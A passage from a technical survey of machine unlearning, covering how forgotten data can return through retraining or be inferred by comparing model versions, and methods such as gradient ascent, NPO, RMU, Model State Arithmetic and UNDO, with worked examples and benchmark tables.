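Accuracy on these images was also near 50% after SCRUB, random relabelling or Circuit Breakers, which pushes a network's inner features away from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the networks for ten more epochs on the retain set alone, with a low learning rate. Accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%. Accuracy also recovered after NegGrad+ in a longer run of 300 epochs. Since the extra training contained none of the forgotten images, the information must have been in the unlearned weights.

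A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The retained example has the inputs (1, 1), the forgotten example has (1, 0), and the correct output for both is 2. Training on both gives the weights (2, 0). Suppose an unlearning method then lowers the first weight to 1.

| Stage | Weights | Output for the forgotten example | Output for the retained example |
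|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| Unlearned | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Unlearned, then trained on the retained example | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Retrained from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 2 |

After unlearning, the model's output for the forgotten example exactly matches the retrained model's, but its weights still hold a trace of that example. Further training on the retained example raises both weights equally, which brings the output for the forgotten example halfway back to its old value. The same training doesn't change the retrained model, because it already fits the retained example.

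Siddiqui and colleagues found that methods were harder to reverse when they moved the weights further, as continued training with a penalty on large weights did. The most resistant methods, which also had the lowest test accuracy, included adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight before training on the retain set, and directly rewarding distance from the original weights. Rounding the weights can restore forgotten knowledge in language models, but it did not in these classifiers.

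The result matters for Amnesiac unlearning and UNSIR because both can end with training on retained data. When a network has to forget a whole class, this training also works against recovery by lowering the forgotten label's score. In Tarun and colleagues' tests, the repair step lowered accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class but raised it slightly on a forgotten face.

With example forgetting, the label stays in use, so nothing suppresses it. Graves and colleagues recommend Amnesiac unlearning for this situation, when requests are small and barely change the weights. By the distance rule, these deletions might be easy to reverse. Siddiqui and colleagues deleted 500 images but did not test subtraction. With batches of 64, deleting that many images by subtraction would remove nearly half of the updates and move the weights much further. Both predictions remain open. A developer who repairs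 a network should measure accuracy on the forget set before and after the repair, and again if the network later trains on the same data.

### Comparing two versions of a network

An attacker who has the network from before and after unlearning can see exactly what changed. Graves and colleagues exclude this attacker, but such an attacker is the worst case for their method, because without fine-tuning the difference between the two sets of weights is the sum of the updates from the sensitive batches.

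Subtracting an update can reveal the training value it was meant to erase. In the model with one parameter, which trained on the values 2, 10 and 2, subtraction took the parameter from 3.75 to −0.75. An observer who sees both numbers learns that the deleted update was 4.50. If they also know that the parameter was at 1.00 before that update, and that the update was half the distance to the training value, they can calculate the deleted value exactly as 1.00 + 4.50/0.5 = 10.

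In a real network, each update mixes the deleted example with others. If a developer deletes one image after ten epochs of training, that image contributed to all ten updates that make up the difference between the weights before and after deletion, while most of the others contributed to only one. A deletion that affects nearly every batch reveals less about particular images, because the difference covers almost all of training. Fine-tuning also makes the difference harder to interpret.

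Gradient ascent has a similar weakness. After a single step, the two versions' weights differ by the learning rate times the gradient of the forget set, computed at the original weights, which the observer already has. The observer could compute the gradient of any photograph they suspect was deleted and check how closely it matches that difference. UNSIR should leak less because it never uses the deleted images. Its changes can reveal which class the developer removed, but nothing about the images beyond what the original model already contained.

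Researchers have recovered information about deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that identified deleted examples from the change in a model's predictions. It also describes the unlearning inversion attack of Hu and colleagues (2024), which infers features and labels of the deleted data from the two models. Zheng and colleagues consider access to both versions unrealistic, since a company normally replaces the old model with the new one. That is reasonable for a model that runs only on the company's servers, but if the company has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep the old version.

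### Finding the forgotten class from one version

Zheng and colleagues tried to identify the forgotten class from the unlearned model alone. They propose that an attacker with the weights and a small sample of training data train new last layers on different groups of images and compare each with the model's own last layer. A layer trained on retained classes should resemble the model's own more than a layer trained on the forgotten class does. Their proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, including that the features of different classes are at right angles.

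Their other attacks need no training data. The attacker runs model inversion on every label and records how high a probability each one reaches. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients for the inversion, and one who doesn't can try random changes and keep the ones that work best. In deep networks, the resulting images look like noise to a person, but the network usually assigns the target label a very high probability unless it belongs to the forgotten class.

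Suppose nine labels reach a probability of 0.99 and one reaches 0.40. The average is 0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so a rule that flags any label more than two standard deviations below the average picks out the tenth. Zheng and colleagues tested their attacks against five unlearning methods on four sets of small images and report high success rates, though each attack had its own weaknesses.

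The low confidence also appeared in a network retrained without the class, so this kind of leak does not mean that an unlearning method has failed to match retraining. An attacker can find out which label the network cannot use. In a face-recognition network where each label is a person, that would reveal who had been removed.

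## Gradient ascent, noise and checkpoint arithmetic in language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The text has no class labels, so a forget set may be a set of passages (such as pages with people's addresses), a set of facts, or a hazardous skill. The same fact can appear in thousands of documents in different wording, so a model retrained without one of them could probably still reproduce it. When the target is a skill, the forget set need not come from the training data, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The standard for comparison is then a model trained on data filtered to remove everything directly related to the skill.

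Since the log for Amnesiac unlearning would be impractically large, researchers began with gradient ascent.

### Ascent on memorised passages

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied ascent to three GPT-Neo models. For a passage with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training loss is

$$L(\theta; x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

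and ascent raises it. They took passages of 200 tokens that the models could partly recite and unlearned 32 at a time. They stopped when the model recited them no better than passages it had never seen, according to two measures. Extraction likelihood is the share of ten-token runs in the model's continuation that also occur in the rest of the passage. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model ranks as the most likely next one. The table gives averages over five groups of passages.

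| Model size | Extraction likelihood: before | After | Unseen text | Accuracy on nine benchmarks: before | After | Dialogue score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% | 1.0% | 4.99% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6% | 1.9% | 5.68% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4% | 1.6% | 5.53% | 52.3% | 51.9% | 11.5 | 11.1 |

The largest model kept almost all of its abilities and needed the fewest epochs. But extraction likelihood ended well below the level for unseen text, which is more forgetting than retraining without the data would produce. This probably happened because memorisation accuracy fell more slowly and the ascent continued until both measures had met their targets.

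Unlearning 128 passages at once damaged models of every size. Splitting them into four groups of 32 and unlearning one group after another caused almost no damage, and the later groups took less time. Jang and colleagues suggest that the unlearning had generalised, meaning the model may have been learning to avoid reproducing memorised text of any kind. Similarly, in tests by Hayes and colleagues, gradient ascent on some random strings raised the loss on others.

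The drop in benchmark scores also depended on the kind of text being unlearned. Ten epochs of gradient ascent on eight passages lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.4 points when the passages were emails and by 4.5 points when they were patent descriptions. In one example, the model recited a publisher's list of office addresses in full before unlearning. Afterward, it reproduced about 3% of the list and then generated meaningless phrases about "levels".

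### Slowing the ascent

Broken text became a much bigger problem in later tests. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The model can know about these authors only from the fine-tuning that precedes unlearning, and it must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and the researchers count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

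When gradient ascent was used to make a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then quickly fell. For 5% and 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05. The model's general ability soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish. As in image classifiers, the gradient stays large after the model stops giving the unwanted answer. In a language model, the continued updates also change the weights that produce ordinary sentences.

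Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) weakens this push as the forget text becomes unlikely. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse ones. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)$ the original model's probability. Averaged over the forget set, the loss to minimise is

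$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}$$

Plain ascent amounts to minimising $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradients of the two losses differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla L_{\text{ascent}} = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}} \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

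The factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly it shrinks, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

| Probability relative to the original model | Factor with $\beta = 1$ | Factor with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| $10^{-10}$ | almost 0 | 0.18 |

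The last row is less extreme than it looks, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens becomes about a fifth less likely, the whole answer becomes ten billion times less likely.

For a simple logistic regression with nearly orthogonal examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps, whereas under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. NPO still has no target: the factor depends on the original model's probability and not on the retrained model's, so it also suppresses answers that a retrained model would still give.

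With an added loss on retained data, NPO was the only method in their comparison that made the model forget 10% of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of its ability. With a larger weight on the retained data, NPO could also make it forget 50% or 90%. The model's answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong. The main comparison shows each method at the epoch with its best forget quality. A developer could not identify that epoch without a retrained model. This choice probably helped gradient ascent more than NPO, whose forget quality levelled off.

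Other tests of NPO were less favourable. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) measured a fall in general ability on TOFU from 0.76 to 0.11. They attribute this to NPO suppressing every word of a forgotten answer. In "the author was born in Lisbon", for example, only the city needs to be forgotten, and the model should still be able to use the other words elsewhere. The difference from the more favourable results may also come partly from how much each study trained on retained data.

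Their alternative, Targeted Preference Optimization, first uses another language model to pick out the unwanted words. It then lowers the scores of those words directly and trains the model to keep predicting the rest. NPO instead lowers a word's probability, which can raise the scores of unrelated words and distort the model's other predictions. On TOFU, Targeted Preference Optimization was about as effective as NPO at forgetting and preserved much more of the model's ability. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced ability by 74%.

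### Steering activations in a random direction

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes what happens inside the model instead of directly training its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. If $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer, RMU minimises a loss of the form

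$$\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it, and $\alpha$ weights the retained text. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text toward a target that the later layers cannot use, and the second keeps the activations for retained text close to their original values. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the first term has a minimum, so it stops changing the activations once they reach the target.

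RMU uses noise as a random target for activations, whereas UNSIR feeds noise to the network as input. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for pushing all features alike, although hazardous and harmless knowledge can share features. When Lee and colleagues made a small model forget multiplication and division, RMU cut accuracy on those problems to 6.8%, but it also cut accuracy to 62% on addition and subtraction, which the model was meant to keep. Training the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget text did better, with 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction.

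*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, led to lower average accuracy than NPO or RMU on the WMDP questions, which test hazardous knowledge, and higher accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. UUE also did better than RMU on a 34-billion-parameter model.

### Estimating an update from a saved checkpoint

Model State Arithmetic (MSA), the method in *Revisiting the Past*, is the closest successor to Amnesiac unlearning for language models. It also subtracts a change in the parameters, but estimates that change after the request instead of logging it during training. The developer takes a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model saw the forget set and trains it on the forget set to get $\theta_1$. Separately, the developer trains it on a sample of retained text to get $\theta_2$. The unlearned model is then

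$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \beta(\theta_2 - \theta_0)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the two changes. The second is optional. The work depends on the size of the forget set and not on the length of the original training.

In the one-parameter example, the checkpoint before the 10 is at 1.00, and one step on the 10 takes it to 5.50. The estimated change is 4.50, the same as the logged update. Subtracting all of it from 3.75 would again give −0.75, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the result is 1.50, exactly the retrained value. Choosing $\alpha$ can correct for later training that shrank the effect of the forgotten data. Some value of $\alpha$ always works with one parameter, but in a large model the direction of the change also has to be right.

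The method's developers tested it on three benchmarks, using the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. On TOFU, the model had to forget 10% of the authors, and another language model judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, a retrained model's answer or a wrong answer. On MUSE-Books, the model had to forget 4 of 29 books, and the attack score is the chance that a membership attack ranks a forgotten passage above an unseen one. RESTOR first trains the model on false statements about well-known people or other entities, then tests whether unlearning restores what the model knew before.

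| Model | TOFU: true answer forgotten | TOFU: answer matches retrained model | TOFU: other authors retained | MUSE-Books: attack score | MUSE-Books: knowledge of other books | RESTOR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 14% | 94% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 37.60% |
| Never trained on the forget set | 99% | 99% | 100% | 0.45 | 0.67 | 49.76% |
| MSA | 84% | 42% | 82% | 0.37 | 0.65 | 47.80% |
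| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 34.73% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 36.00% |
| Ascent with descent on retained text | 45% | 23% | 83% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 21.28% |

RMU made the model forget more of the true answers on TOFU than the other methods did, and it preserved the most knowledge about other authors. But the model often refused to answer questions about the forgotten authors, which could reveal whom somebody had asked to remove. MSA matched the retrained model's answers more often than the other methods, though in fewer than half of cases. NPO did not hinder the membership attack on MUSE-Books.

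In the RESTOR tests, NPO, RMU and ascent all left this model with less accurate knowledge than before unlearning, because lowering the probability of a false statement does not bring back the true one it replaced. MSA, which tries to undo the change rather than suppress the answer, recovered 84% of the lost accuracy on the same model. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy had fallen from 64.80% to 44.31%, and MSA brought it back to 63.95%. NPO helped a little on that model, raising accuracy to 48.45%.

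These results may be better than a developer could achieve without a retrained model. On TOFU, the researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using a score that included agreement with the retrained model's answers. They tuned the other methods with the same score, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair.

### Which checkpoint works

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training on about 4 trillion tokens, which made it possible to test how early a checkpoint MSA can use. Training on the forget data came after all of this training.

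| Tokens seen by the checkpoint | TOFU: answer matches retrained model | TOFU: other authors retained | MUSE-Books: attack score | MUSE-Books: knowledge of other books | RESTOR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 31% | 64% | 0.14 | 0.51 | 45.67% |
| 2,207 billion | 40% | 85% | 0.04 | 0.45 | 46.21% |
| 3,691 billion | 44% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 47.27% |
| 3,859 billion | 45% | 83% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 47.64% |
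| All, just before the forget data | 42% | 82% | 0.37 | 0.65 | 47.80% |

A checkpoint from a few hundred billion tokens earlier worked almost as well as the last one. With much older checkpoints, the model lost more of the retained knowledge, though on RESTOR even the oldest still helped. *Revisiting the Past* counts every attack score below the retrained model's 0.45 as full success, but a score of 0.04 is also a failure, because the attack then ranks the forgotten passage below the unseen one 96% of the time. An attacker who reverses the ranking can therefore identify forgotten passages reliably.

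Using a checkpoint from before the forget data matters more than using a recent one. In one test, a smaller Llama model was trained on the TOFU authors and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. Forget quality was 0.42 or 0.70 with checkpoints from before the TOFU authors, but about 10⁻⁹ with one from between the authors and the web text. When the authors appeared both before and after the web text, MSA again needed a checkpoint from before their first appearance.

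This is a serious limitation for facts that occur in many documents. If a fact first appears near the beginning of training, the only checkpoint saved before it is an almost untrained model, and the results for the oldest OLMo checkpoint suggest that an estimate from such a model would be poor. The three benchmarks avoid this problem by introducing the forget data late, in a separate stage.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) brought the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks into one framework because researchers had been testing new methods on only some of them. *K-Bench* (2026) tests 13 methods in language models that work as agents. Some of the methods leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's inputs or reasoning, which preserves its abilities but may leave the knowledge in place.

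### How much returns after further training

The scores in the last two tables do not measure whether forgotten knowledge would return with more training. This is harder to test in a language model than in an image classifier, because training on a forgotten fact can teach it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by collecting facts chosen so that knowing one does not help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all of the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model recovered those answers, they must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

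In each test, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on 628 questions and answered 157 others. Deeb and Roger compared RMU, ascent combined with descent on retained text, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

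For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. This held for historical dates, general knowledge and a filtered version of the WMDP questions. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean 52.8% after retraining, or about four-fifths of the knowledge above guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%.

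Ascent with descent and wrong answers did much better on invented birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. Their recovery rates were below 35%, while RMU's stayed high. The recovery rate is a fraction of the original model's accuracy, so accuracy after retraining was also below 35% for these two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods left almost nothing for the test to recover.

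Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one data set that the model had learned through fine-tuning. If they are right, unlearning looks more thorough on benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model also learns the forget data through fine-tuning, than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

To check that their test could find hidden facts, they taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers and then unlearned them using only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. A low recovery rate still does not prove that the facts are gone, because each fact could be hidden in a different way. The test also cannot measure a skill such as programming, which does not divide into independent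 facts.

In *SoK*, a review of 187 works with new experiments on images and text, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that much unlearning is shallow, so a small change to the weights can bring back what the model seemed to have forgotten. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed gradient-based methods and found none that reliably makes a language model equivalent to a retrained one. They argue that suppression may be enough to stop a model from reciting a copyrighted book to ordinary users, but not to keep hazardous knowledge from someone who has the weights.

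### Damaging the weights before distillation

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model would be slow to relearn the forget data if its predictions matched those of a model that had never seen that data. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until their predictions hardly differed. When both models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

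Matching the retrained model's outputs was therefore not enough, because the old weights still held some of the ability. Distillation, which trains a new model to copy another's outputs, passed on the English without the hidden Korean. It also worked when the copied model had gone through ordinary unlearning.

Distilling into a completely new model takes a lot of computation. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts instead from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

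$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize weights, $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the old weights to remove, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a noise value of 0.5, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The developer then trains this copy to match the outputs of the undamaged unlearned model.

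A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the copy. On Korean, the gain was roughly proportional to the extra computation, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. On multiplication and division, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It saves more on labelling, since the developer needs to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

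In these two tasks, UNDO held up best when the researchers trained the unlearned models on the forget data for up to 500 steps. Ascent with descent lost its effect quickly, and so did training for evenly spread predictions. Two methods designed to resist relearning also weakened considerably. One trains the model toward parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss, and the other, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's inner representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger had also recovered forgotten knowledge from a RepNoise model after trying many training settings.

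Damaging the weights mattered more than using noise to do it. Changing $\beta$ had little effect for most values of $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights could also work. In the most realistic test, on the WMDP questions with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, which meant adding no noise. UNDO made both RMU and training for evenly spread predictions more resistant to seven kinds of relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and ability. The researchers think too little distillation caused this, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.
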